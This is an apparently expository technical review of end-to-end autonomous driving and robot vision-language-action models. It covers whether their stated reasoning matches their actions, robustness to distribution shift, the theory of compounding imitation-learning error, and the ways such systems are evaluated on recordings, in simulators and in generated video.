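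The same method did not improve the success rate of a robot-arm model called DeepThinkVLA, which went from 78.9% to 78.3%, even though the model's statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct. Before the corrections, when the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way in the next action chunk only 9.0% of the time. It moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and hardly moved in the remaining cases. Some of those idle cases may be harmless, because an arm still approaching a cup doesn't need to close its fingers yet, but the opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

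*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from the same model. In its tasks, one scene allows ten different goals, so only language can tell the robot what to do. When the instruction named the wrong object, correct reasoning recovered more than half of the lost success. Wrong reasoning also hurt performance when the instruction was right. This is compatible with the earlier result if the model relies on text mainly when the image leaves the goal open, as the argument in *APT* would suggest. A result from one set of tasks therefore can't establish that a model follows its reasoning in general.

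A model's design also affects how much its reasoning influences its actions. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) compared models that write their reasoning before acting with models that choose an action and explain it afterwards. It found that wrong reasoning strongly changed decisions in the models that write first. *ARC* (2026) found that the part of a robot model that generates actions attended little to ordinary reasoning text. It attended more after training on text that linked each action to its intended effect.

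### Why a sound explanation says little about the command

Even if the reasoning is true and influences the path, it leaves out most of what determines whether the car stops in time. "Slow down for the pedestrian" is consistent with braking at 2 metres per second squared or at 6. From 50 km/h, the car needs 48 metres to stop at the lower rate and 16 at the higher, so only the harder braking would avoid hitting a pedestrian 30 metres ahead.

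Good driving scores don't show that a model's reasoning is sound either. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) points out that measures of path error and collisions don't assess the reasoning behind a path. It compared driving models with the general-purpose models they came from and found that training for driving had lowered scores on questions about cause and effect by between 2 and 34 percentage points.

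Written reasoning is still useful. If it mentions a stopped van that isn't there, engineers have a fault to investigate. It may also improve the driving. In 75 hard simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of runs, against 17% for a version without reasoning. But a reassuring explanation is much weaker evidence of safety than an alarming one is of a fault, so testers need to check the command itself.

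### The dispute over modules

Developers of end-to-end models object to hand-designed interfaces because the planner can't use information they leave out. A box labelled "pedestrian" might record a woman's position, size and speed, but not that she is looking at her phone, unless an engineer thought to add a field for it. *Alpamayo-R1* gives a second reason for removing these interfaces, which is that developers can then train the whole system together and improve it with more data. Joint training focuses learning on the errors that change the planned path.

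This is a strong argument about performance, and Li and colleagues describe a similar shift in general-purpose robots. But when the objective is to copy a driver, training favours whatever predicts the driver's action, and the brake indicator predicts it very well. A narrow interface discards useful information, but it also prevents some shortcuts, because a planner that never receives the dashboard image can't learn to rely on the indicator. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that current end-to-end models remain fragile in rare, dangerous situations.

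The main argument for modules is that engineers can gather evidence by testing each part separately. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* says that public evidence for end-to-end models still consists mostly of benchmark scores, and that formal verification of them is much less developed. Evidence from testing modules can still become outdated, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

Because an end-to-end car has no separate modules, some researchers organise its safety argument by stage of development instead. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) does this, with stages for setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. Each claim then belongs to a stage, but this structure can't show whether a particular crash began with an error in perception or in decision-making.

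### Hybrids that keep some outputs open to inspection

Many developers now try to combine end-to-end learning with intermediate outputs that people can read. Waymo's system, the largest example in service, passes both explicit objects and learned features to the part that generates the path. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a similar compromise, in which modules are trained jointly but produce readable outputs at the boundaries between them or on side branches.

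Even a model without modular interfaces can supply some of these outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes obstacle detections, lane estimates and control commands from TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model, and passes them to a separate safety layer. Such a layer can flag a path that runs through a detected obstacle, however the network produced it. But if the network missed the obstacle, its detections won't help the layer flag the path.

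What engineers can conclude from an output depends on where it sits in the network. If the object list comes from a side branch, it may correctly include the woman even though she has no effect on the path. An explanation that doesn't affect the action has the same weakness. If the list feeds the planner, engineers can delete her from it and see whether the path changes. In a design like Waymo's, the path might stay the same because the learned features also carry information about her. That second source of information may make the car safer, but it also means engineers can't use the list alone to explain why the car brakes.

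## Distribution shift: unfamiliar inputs and errors that build up

A network that has learned to brake when a dashboard indicator lights up looks competent while a human is driving but fails when it controls the car itself. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is used. This difference can come from a change in surroundings, as when a car is first used in a new city, or from the system's own actions, as when a small steering error puts the car somewhere no demonstrator drove.

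### Changed appearance, changed mix and new situations

Let $s$ be a situation, such as a pedestrian about to cross, and $x$ the sensor data it produces. The training data follows some distribution

$$P(s,x) = P(s)\,P(x\mid s)$$

and either factor can change.

When $P(x\mid s)$ changes, familiar situations look different. For example, snow may cover the markings of a crossing, or a robot trained on a white worktop may have to pick up a cup from a black worktop. The right action is still the same, and the picture may be perfectly sharp, unlike one from a dazzled camera.

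When $P(s)$ changes, familiar situations occur in new proportions. A car trained in quiet suburbs meets far more cyclists in a city centre, and a robot trained mostly on empty cups finds many full ones in a café. Suppose a car mishandles one in 1,000 encounters with cyclists and one in 100,000 other encounters. If cyclists go from 1% to 20% of encounters, its failures rise from about 2 to about 21 per 100,000 encounters, even though it handles each kind as well as before. A developer who has measured the failure rate for each kind can predict this rise.

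No such prediction is possible for a wholly new situation, where $P(s)$ was zero in training. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a simulation in which a driving policy trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, controlled four cars in Boston. One drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and none of the four reached its goal. For a robot, the equivalent might be a request to pick up a kind of object absent from its training data.

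A move to a new place usually brings all of these changes at once. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes, then tested it on recorded drives in three districts of Singapore. The average path error rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore, and the collision rate of the planned paths rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. These figures don't separate the effect of left-hand traffic from that of unfamiliar streets.

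### Robots that fail when the camera moves

Controlled experiments can separate the causes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many policies score above 90%, and varies seven things: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the image. The table gives success rates, in percent, for some of the ten models tested.

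| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |

New lighting or a new background lowered performance much less than a new camera position or starting pose. Camera position probably matters because, if the camera moves, a cup at the same place in the image is at a different place on the table. A policy that has learned to link image positions to arm movements then reaches for the wrong spot. OpenVLA-OFT was less affected when it had a wrist camera, possibly because that camera moves with the arm. Some camera changes were large, up to twice the original distance, but others were tilts of only 2 to 10 degrees.

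Fei and colleagues then built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, and newer models do better on it. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model called ABot-M0, which succeeded in 96.8% of the standard tasks and, with no further training, in 80.0% of the altered ones. It was still weaker with a moved camera (65.7%) or a new starting pose (60.8%). The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 87.8% overall and 96.2% with new starting poses, but only 60.9% with a moved camera. Another model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), fell to 9.8% with a moved camera. A buyer who compared only overall scores could choose a model that fails under a condition that matters in their building.

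Larger changes don't always do more harm either. In the household simulations of *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), turning the camera didn't lower performance at the mildest of three levels, but lowered it by 19 percentage points at the middle level and 14 at the most severe. The gap between the last two may not be real, but passing a test at the most severe level would still be weak evidence that a system can handle milder ones.

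### Unfamiliar objects and real robots

In *MESA*, a harder test from November 2026, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues trained seven policies on the same simulated demonstrations. They tested the policies separately on new positions, new examples of familiar objects, new combinations of familiar steps and new categories of object. Every scene allowed several tasks, so a policy couldn't succeed by ignoring the instruction.

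The best policy, π0.5, completed 62.8% of familiar single-arm tasks, but 46.7% of new combinations and 26.4% of tasks with new categories. Wilcox and colleagues also recorded how often a policy completed some other task that the scene allowed. With success rate $S$ and wrong-task rate $D$, they define the language following rate as

$$L = \frac{S}{S+D}$$

For π0.5, this figure fell from 87.6% on familiar tasks to 44.1% with new categories, so it completed a wrong task more often than the right one. The arm still worked, but the model often failed to match the word to the object.

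The same experiments suggest that other models have this knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model with no training on these tasks, controlled the two-armed robot by issuing commands through software tools. It succeeded in 52.4% of the tasks with new categories, compared with 18.6% for π0.5. On the tasks that were familiar to π0.5, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse, succeeding in 41.2% compared with 68.7% for π0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol was poor at passing objects between hands and at working hinged or sliding parts.

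Physical robots show similar weaknesses. *WLA³* (2026) tested policies on six tasks with an AgiBot G1 robot after changing the placement of objects, the lighting or the background. Its own model succeeded 81.9% of the time and π0.5 about 66%. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), a humanoid had to carry a box to a table. Moving the table by 30 centimetres reduced π0.5's score from 70% to 40% and that of the paper's own model from about 87% to 73%.

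Practice can recover some of the performance lost on unfamiliar inputs. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a real arm picked carrots off a moving conveyor. After ordinary training, it succeeded in 24 of 25 familiar set-ups but only 8 of 25 unfamiliar ones. Two further rounds of learning from a reward raised its successes in unfamiliar set-ups to 17 of 25. But in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy failed every time when the positions of objects were swapped in five simulated tasks, with or without reinforcement learning.

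### More varied training data

A policy that fails when the camera moves can be trained with many camera positions. Fei and colleagues did this with more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Compared with a similar model trained without them, success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software generated the changes in the training data and in the tests, so the moved camera views in the tests were not very different from those in training.

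Variety also mattered more than volume in other experiments. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that success with new places and objects roughly follows a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) adds that the benefit of extra demonstrations levelled off at about 50 per place-object pair. With 32 such pairs, the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new surroundings. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) reports a similar result after 125 kilometres of driving by real robots in four countries. More data from the same places soon stopped helping, but data from additional places continued to help.

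A power law also means that each further gain requires more places than the last. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of places, for example, going from 90% to 99% success would take 100 times as many places, or 3,200 instead of 32.

Training a robot on one kind of variety may not prepare it for another. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), extra training on more scenes with a single object raised success in new scenes by up to 36.5 percentage points. But the same training at first made the policy perform worse with new objects.

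Wilcox and colleagues doubled their training data by adding demonstrations from 736 extra tasks, but found no consistent benefit. For π0.5, none of the five test scores changed significantly. However, they kept the total amount of training the same, so the policies trained about half as much on the original demonstrations. A longer run might have given a different result. *Physical AI* notes that such controlled studies are still rare. For now, the evidence supports varying in training whatever will vary in use, but developers can do this only for changes they anticipate.

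### Tasks completed unsafely

All these scores count completed tasks, but a robot can complete a task while holding its arm against a hot pan. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and table edges. Their 13 categories of safety problem cover physical hazards, bad instructions and impaired vision. Throughout each task, software tracks the robot's safety margin for each hazard, such as its distance from a hot surface minus the minimum safe distance. A negative margin counts as a violation, and a small positive one adds to a running risk total, which grows faster the closer the robot gets to the hazard.

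The strongest of the four models with full results, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 48% of its attempts. In 6% of all attempts it completed the task but committed a violation, and in another 15% it committed a violation and failed the task. The weakest, ACT, completed 32% of its attempts and committed violations in 49%. The three weaker models were also less safe when they failed, committing violations in 43% to 54% of their failed attempts, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-OFT.

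Lyu and colleagues then made ten of the scenarios progressively harder in three ways and tested five models. Changes to the physical layout reduced safe success the most. Degraded vision also reduced it substantially, while ordinary rewording of the instruction had little effect. This ranking calls for caution because the harder layouts also added hazards and left less room to move, so they would have been more dangerous even for a robot that knew them well. There is also no common scale for comparing a step in layout with a step in lighting.

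The vision result is more worrying for anyone who relies on success rates, because as the images got worse, the risk cost rose early and sharply, before the rate of safe success had fallen very far. The robots still finished many tasks but moved closer to hazards on the way. In one successful attempt at lifting a pot, the arm spent about 62% of the time inside a warning zone or beyond a safety limit.

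Completion and safety can also diverge in driving. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained three policies in one simulated town and tested them in four others, where their average success rates ranged from 5.8% to 14.3%. The policy with the lowest success rate had the slowest collisions, averaging about 5 km/h compared with 11 km/h for the other two.

In Lyu and colleagues' tests, ambiguous and hostile instructions did much more harm than rewording. People can also tamper with what a camera captures or, as Li and colleagues point out, with the training data. An attacker looks for the inputs that cause failure, so good average performance under natural changes is little protection.

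### How a policy's own mistakes lead it astray

Distribution shift can occur even if the world hasn't changed since training. Skilled drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovering from the edge. If a policy trained on those recordings drifts towards the kerb, its next image is slightly unfamiliar, which makes another mistake more likely.

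Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps and that, in situations the demonstrator would meet, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Until its first mistake, the policy has done what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in such situations. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $t\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the first mistake puts it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong too. The expected number of lost steps is then at most

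$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

which grows with the square of the task's length. If mistakes cluster near the start, more of the task is lost, and the general bound is $T^2\varepsilon$.

Take an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 500 steps, or 50 seconds at ten decisions a second. If mistakes strike independently and the policy never recovers from the first one, the exact expected loss is

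$$T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big]}{\varepsilon} \approx 500 - 393 = 107$$

steps. About 61% of runs contain no mistake, and the other 39% lose roughly 270 steps each. If each mistake costs only the step on which it happens, the expected loss is $T\varepsilon$, or 0.5 steps. Doubling the length of the task raises the first figure to about 368 and the second to 1.

In both cases the policy agrees with the demonstrator on 99.9% of recorded steps. The difference between 107 and 0.5 comes from what happens after a mistake, and recordings of good driving contain little information about that.

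### Correcting the policy where it goes wrong

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the first widely used remedy, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Training begins with ordinary demonstrations. The policy then performs the task itself, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into. Engineers add these corrected examples to the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. If the policy tends to drift towards the kerb, the data soon includes examples of steering back.

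Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Extra laps by the human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

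The theory behind DAgger limits the extra cost to

$$uT\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within ten steps, the loss in the 500-step example is at most 5 steps. But no amount of correction makes a broken cup whole. When a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ is close to $T$ and the quadratic growth returns.

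DAgger also requires letting an unfinished policy make mistakes, which is acceptable in a game but dangerous on a road. One solution is to let the policy make them in simulation. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), a software agent collects corrections for a simulated robot's failed attempts at stacking cups. The corrections improved the policy after more ordinary demonstrations had stopped helping.

### Whether longer tasks must be harder

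Later theory has made the picture both better and worse. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for length can disappear without any corrections from an expert. Let $J$ be the expected total reward for a task, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the learned policy. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

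where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The length $T$ doesn't appear.

The result requires training with the logarithmic loss, the objective described earlier for vision-language-action models. The same parameters must serve every step, some policy in the set must match the expert, and the total reward must not grow with the length of the task. If every step earns a reward, $R$ grows with $T$, and the reward lost relative to the expert grows in proportion to $T$, not to its square.

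This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, because they took the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how low training can push it. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so under these conditions the chance of going wrong anywhere in a task depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. If that chance is 1%, the policy loses at most 1% of the reward on average, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. But people don't always act the same way in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues show that for such experts, quadratic growth can be unavoidable when every step earns a reward.

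Robots raise a further difficulty, because steering angles and joint positions are continuous. A policy can copy a choice between "left" and "right" exactly, but it will never match a steering angle to the last decimal place. It deviates a little at every step, and what matters is whether the deviations shrink or grow. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by $\rho$ and adds a new error $e$:

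$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + e$$

If $e$ is 1 millimetre and $\rho$ is 0.98, the car settles 5 centimetres off its line. If $\rho$ is 1.02 instead, the car is 2.6 metres off after 200 steps.

A machine's natural stability, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves, isn't enough to keep $\rho$ below 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* by constructing problems in which the machine is stable, both by itself and under the expert's control, yet a simple imitator's error in operation exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with $T$. A simple imitator is one that always takes similar actions in similar situations, with at most some fixed random noise.

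The proof involves two possible machines, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which machine it has, and the actions that steady one would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both but would imitate the expert poorly. Any policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of the machines, and small errors then grow. If the machine is already unstable without control, as a balancing robot is, exponential error growth can make every method that learns from recordings alone fail.

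These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't establish how common they are. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions imitated its expert no worse over longer walks. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the ideal path and the expert's control is stable. More complex policies, including those that output action chunks, can also avoid it in the constructed worst cases.

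In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested why chunks help. On 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as one that carried out whole chunks, so committing to a sequence was not essential. If a policy's reaction to its latest small deviation makes the deviation grow, acting on older images can interrupt the cycle. But it also makes the robot slower to respond to other kinds of shift, such as somebody moving the cup.

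### Why rare situations remain after much driving

An expert can correct a policy only in situations that come up while the expert is there. With enough driving, it might seem that nearly everything would come up. It doesn't, because there are so many kinds of unusual event. If kind $i$ occurs $\lambda_i$ times per mile on average, then after $n$ miles of recorded driving the cars still meet kinds that are missing from the data at a rate of

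$$r(n) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, e^{-\lambda_i n}$$

per mile. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles, so that a car meets one of them every 10,000 miles. After 500 million miles, the developer has recorded more than 99% of these kinds. Now add a million rarer kinds that each occur once in 10 billion miles. Together they are just as common, one every 10,000 miles, but the developer has recorded only about 5% of them. Something new still turns up about every 10,400 miles.

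A very large fleet encounters rare events more often. At the 200 million miles a day that Tesla claims, its cars would encounter a typical rarer kind of event once every 50 days. But the company still has to find that event in its data, and a single example has little influence on training. If a model gets one example in a million completely wrong, its average accuracy falls by only 0.0001 percentage points. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs can help developers find such examples. Once developers know which ones matter, they can repeat or simulate them to give them more weight in training.

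Familiar conditions can also combine into unfamiliar ones. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) measures how driving policies respond when several conditions change at once, such as season, weather, time of day and other road users. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and found that the pairs generally reduced success more than the separate effects would predict. If one change cuts success to 80% of normal and another cuts it to 60%, independent effects would cut it to 48% when both occur, and the actual figure would tend to be lower. Testing one change at a time can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

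Engineers can also create difficult encounters deliberately. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, among aggressive simulated vehicles. Both models could drive well in steady traffic but performed markedly worse among these vehicles. The method generates many dangerous cut-ins, which are rare in ordinary recordings, but it won't produce other hazards, such as a mattress in the road, unless someone thinks to include them.

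## Testing on recorded data, in simulators and in generated video

The cheapest way to check a new driving model is to run it on recordings of past drives, which lets a developer score it on thousands of scenes overnight. Simulators cost more but come closer to real driving, and some developers now also test in video that a neural network generates as the car or robot moves. All these tests are safe to run, which makes them useful for finding dangerous faults. It is harder to establish whether their results hold on a real street, and most of the driving studies below checked one kind of simulation only against another.

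### Distance from the human's path

A test on recorded data is an open-loop test, meaning that the system's output doesn't change its next input. The traditional score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned path and the path the human drove:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t - h_t\rVert$$

Here $x_t$ is the car's planned position at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the human's position at that step.

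Suppose a cyclist has stopped in the middle of a wide lane, and the human driver passed 1.5 metres to the left. A model that passes 1.5 metres to the right is 3 metres from the human's path. A model that drives straight into the cyclist is only 1.5 metres from that path, so it gets the better score.

The recording also follows the human's path whatever the model does, so the test never reaches the situations that the model's own mistakes would create.

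In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer in the CARLA simulator and compared each model's steering error on recordings with its success at reaching destinations. Among the half with the lowest errors, the correlation between error and success had a strength of only 0.39. Of two models with similar errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Adding recordings from cameras angled to the left and right raised the strength of the correlation to 0.77, probably because those images resemble what a car records after it has gone off course.

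In 2023, a small network called AD-MLP matched the best published path errors on the nuScenes dataset without using any camera images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a stricter version that received only the car's speed, acceleration and turning, plus a command such as "turn left". Its average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two well-known end-to-end models. About 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. When the researchers gave VAD blank images, its plans hardly changed. A new measure showed that the network without cameras crossed the edge of the road in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for UniAD. The standard scores had not included these crossings.

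### NAVSIM and pseudo-simulation

*NAVSIM* (2024) kept the real recordings but replaced distance from the human with the consequences of the plan. The model plans once, from real sensor data. Software then moves the car along that plan for four seconds while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

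NC is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is zero if it leaves the road. TTC rewards keeping a time margin before any collision, EP rewards progress along the route, and C rewards comfort. A car can now score well by passing the cyclist on the right, but it scores zero if it hits the cyclist. *NAVSIM* also removes easy scenes. Holding the same speed and direction scored 79% on the full set of recordings but only 22% on the filtered set, on which human drivers scored 95%.

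*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes in CARLA. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90 across eight models, which is a small sample. In a separate group of seven models, displacement error had no significant correlation with driving results. The Bench2Drive score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions. NAVSIM's progress subscore predicted the Bench2Drive score better (0.83) than its collision subscore did (0.45), partly because all eight models had similar collision subscores, between 97.8 and 99.5.

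SafeDrive was the best of the eight models at avoiding collisions but came only fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say the version of the scoring rules they used counts slowness separately.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) is less encouraging about open-loop tests. The measure it proposes had a correlation of 0.69 with simulated driving scores, the highest of those it compared. Two measures that had looked promising in Codevilla and colleagues' experiments had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56, so a measure that works for one group of models may not work for another.

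A NAVSIM test still ends before the model has to deal with the results of its plan. Pseudo-simulation, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, adds a second stage. Before any model takes the test, software generates images of the scene as it might look four seconds later from various positions, up to 2 metres to either side of the human's path. The model plans from each of these positions, and the positions closest to where its first plan ended count most:

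$$s = s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_2^{\,i}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first plan scores $s_1$ and ends at $\hat{x}$. The plan from position $x^i$ scores $s_2^{\,i}$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If a model's first plan drifts a metre towards the kerb, its second-stage score depends mainly on how well it recovers from there.

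For 83 planners, these scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop simulation results ($R^2 = 0.8$), compared with 70% for a single stage. Each scene needed 13 runs of the planner on average instead of 80. But the planners received the true positions of all objects, not images, so the result supports the two-stage method but does not show whether the generated images are good enough.

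Cao and colleagues checked the generated images separately. A camera-based model scored 62.3 with real images and 61.0 with generated images from the same positions. With generated images from the shifted positions, it scored 44.2. They attribute the drop mainly to the model performing poorly away from the human driver's path. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because no real images exist from those positions. They also removed scenes with water drops or flare on the cameras, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the conditions in NHTSA's Tesla investigation. They do not claim that their scores predict performance on real roads.

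### What a simulator has to get right

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change its next input. The simulator produces new sensor data, the driving system responds, and the simulator moves the car and everyone around it, typically ten or more times a second. Small steering errors can therefore build up, and a model that brakes only when the brake indicator is on will fail as it would in a real car. The result is useful only if the images, the other road users and the physics are realistic enough.

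The simulator CARLA draws its streets with a game engine, and the images differ from real ones in texture, lighting and noise. Even simulators that reconstruct real scenes can change a model's behaviour. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tested the driving model UniAD on real images and on versions of the same drives from four simulators. UniAD's path error was 0.76 metres with the real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 metres with the simulated ones. A model may fail in simulation because of the images, and engineers could waste weeks fixing a fault that doesn't occur on the road.

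The easiest way to simulate other drivers is to replay their recorded movements. But if the test car brakes earlier than the original car did, the replayed car behind will drive into it. A common alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes each car keep a suitable gap from the one ahead. Pseudo-simulation uses it for vehicles, which keep to the centre of their lanes. Pedestrians still follow their recorded paths, so a pedestrian waiting at a crossing can't respond to the car slowing down by stepping out. Simulated drivers who never misjudge a gap or cut in may make a street look safer than it is.

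Simplified physics can be wrong in emergencies, which matter most for safety. NAVSIM moves its car with a kinematic bicycle model, which calculates the turn from the speed and steering angle and ignores tyre slip. On its own, this model would let a car take a 20-metre-radius bend at 70 km/h. That requires a sideways acceleration of about 19 metres per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. In robot simulators, contact is similarly hard to simulate, especially with cloth, liquids and other things that change shape.

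*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation, hybrid set-ups with a real vehicle, and fully physical tests. It found a perception gap and an actuation gap, which is the difference between how the software tells the vehicle to move and how it actually moves. More realistic images address only the perception gap. Combining a real vehicle with a simulated scene helps with the actuation gap but costs more. The vehicle was a small model on simple tracks, which may have exaggerated both gaps.

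A simulated success rate also depends on where each trial starts. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) tested two robot policies that each succeeded from about 98% of a benchmark's standard starting positions. From other starting positions, one policy succeeded 89.5% of the time and the other 22.1%. A third model mostly handled these positions well.

### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

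Developers can reconstruct a street from recordings of a real drive instead of modelling it by hand. The usual technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, translucent, coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then draw the scene from a slightly different position. *Cam2Sim* (2026) uses this technique to turn recordings into scenarios for the CARLA simulator. In one urban scenario, a camera-based driving model behaved more like it had in the real runs when it received reconstructed images instead of CARLA's own.

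This method works well for questions such as what would have happened if the car had braked half a second later. It can't recover what no camera recorded, such as the pavement behind a parked van, and the images degrade badly if the simulated car's route is very different from the recorded one. Cao and colleagues needed one to two hours of computing to reconstruct each scene.

### Generated video as a test ground

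A world model here is a network trained on video to predict the next images from the current ones and an action. Because it was trained on many other scenes, it can fill in parts that the original cameras never recorded. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, move other road users, or describe new weather in words. Examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, but the announcement includes no comparison of the car's behaviour in generated scenes with its behaviour in real ones.

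The flood is a useful example because two months later an empty Waymo failed to stop for deep water on a real road. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo had simulated that kind of flood. Even if it had, realistic images might not have been enough, because however convincing the car's next movement looks, generated video contains no measurement of the water's depth.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a more direct check for robots, Google DeepMind adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to predict the images from a two-armed robot's four cameras. The robot's policy chooses its next movements from the predicted images, and the video model then generates what follows. The researchers tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in generated video and on real robots, and people judged whether each eight-second attempt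 had succeeded. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

To score the ranking, they used the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the simulator puts the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies that succeed 70% and 71% of the time therefore carries a small penalty, while swapping policies at 40% and 80% carries a large one.

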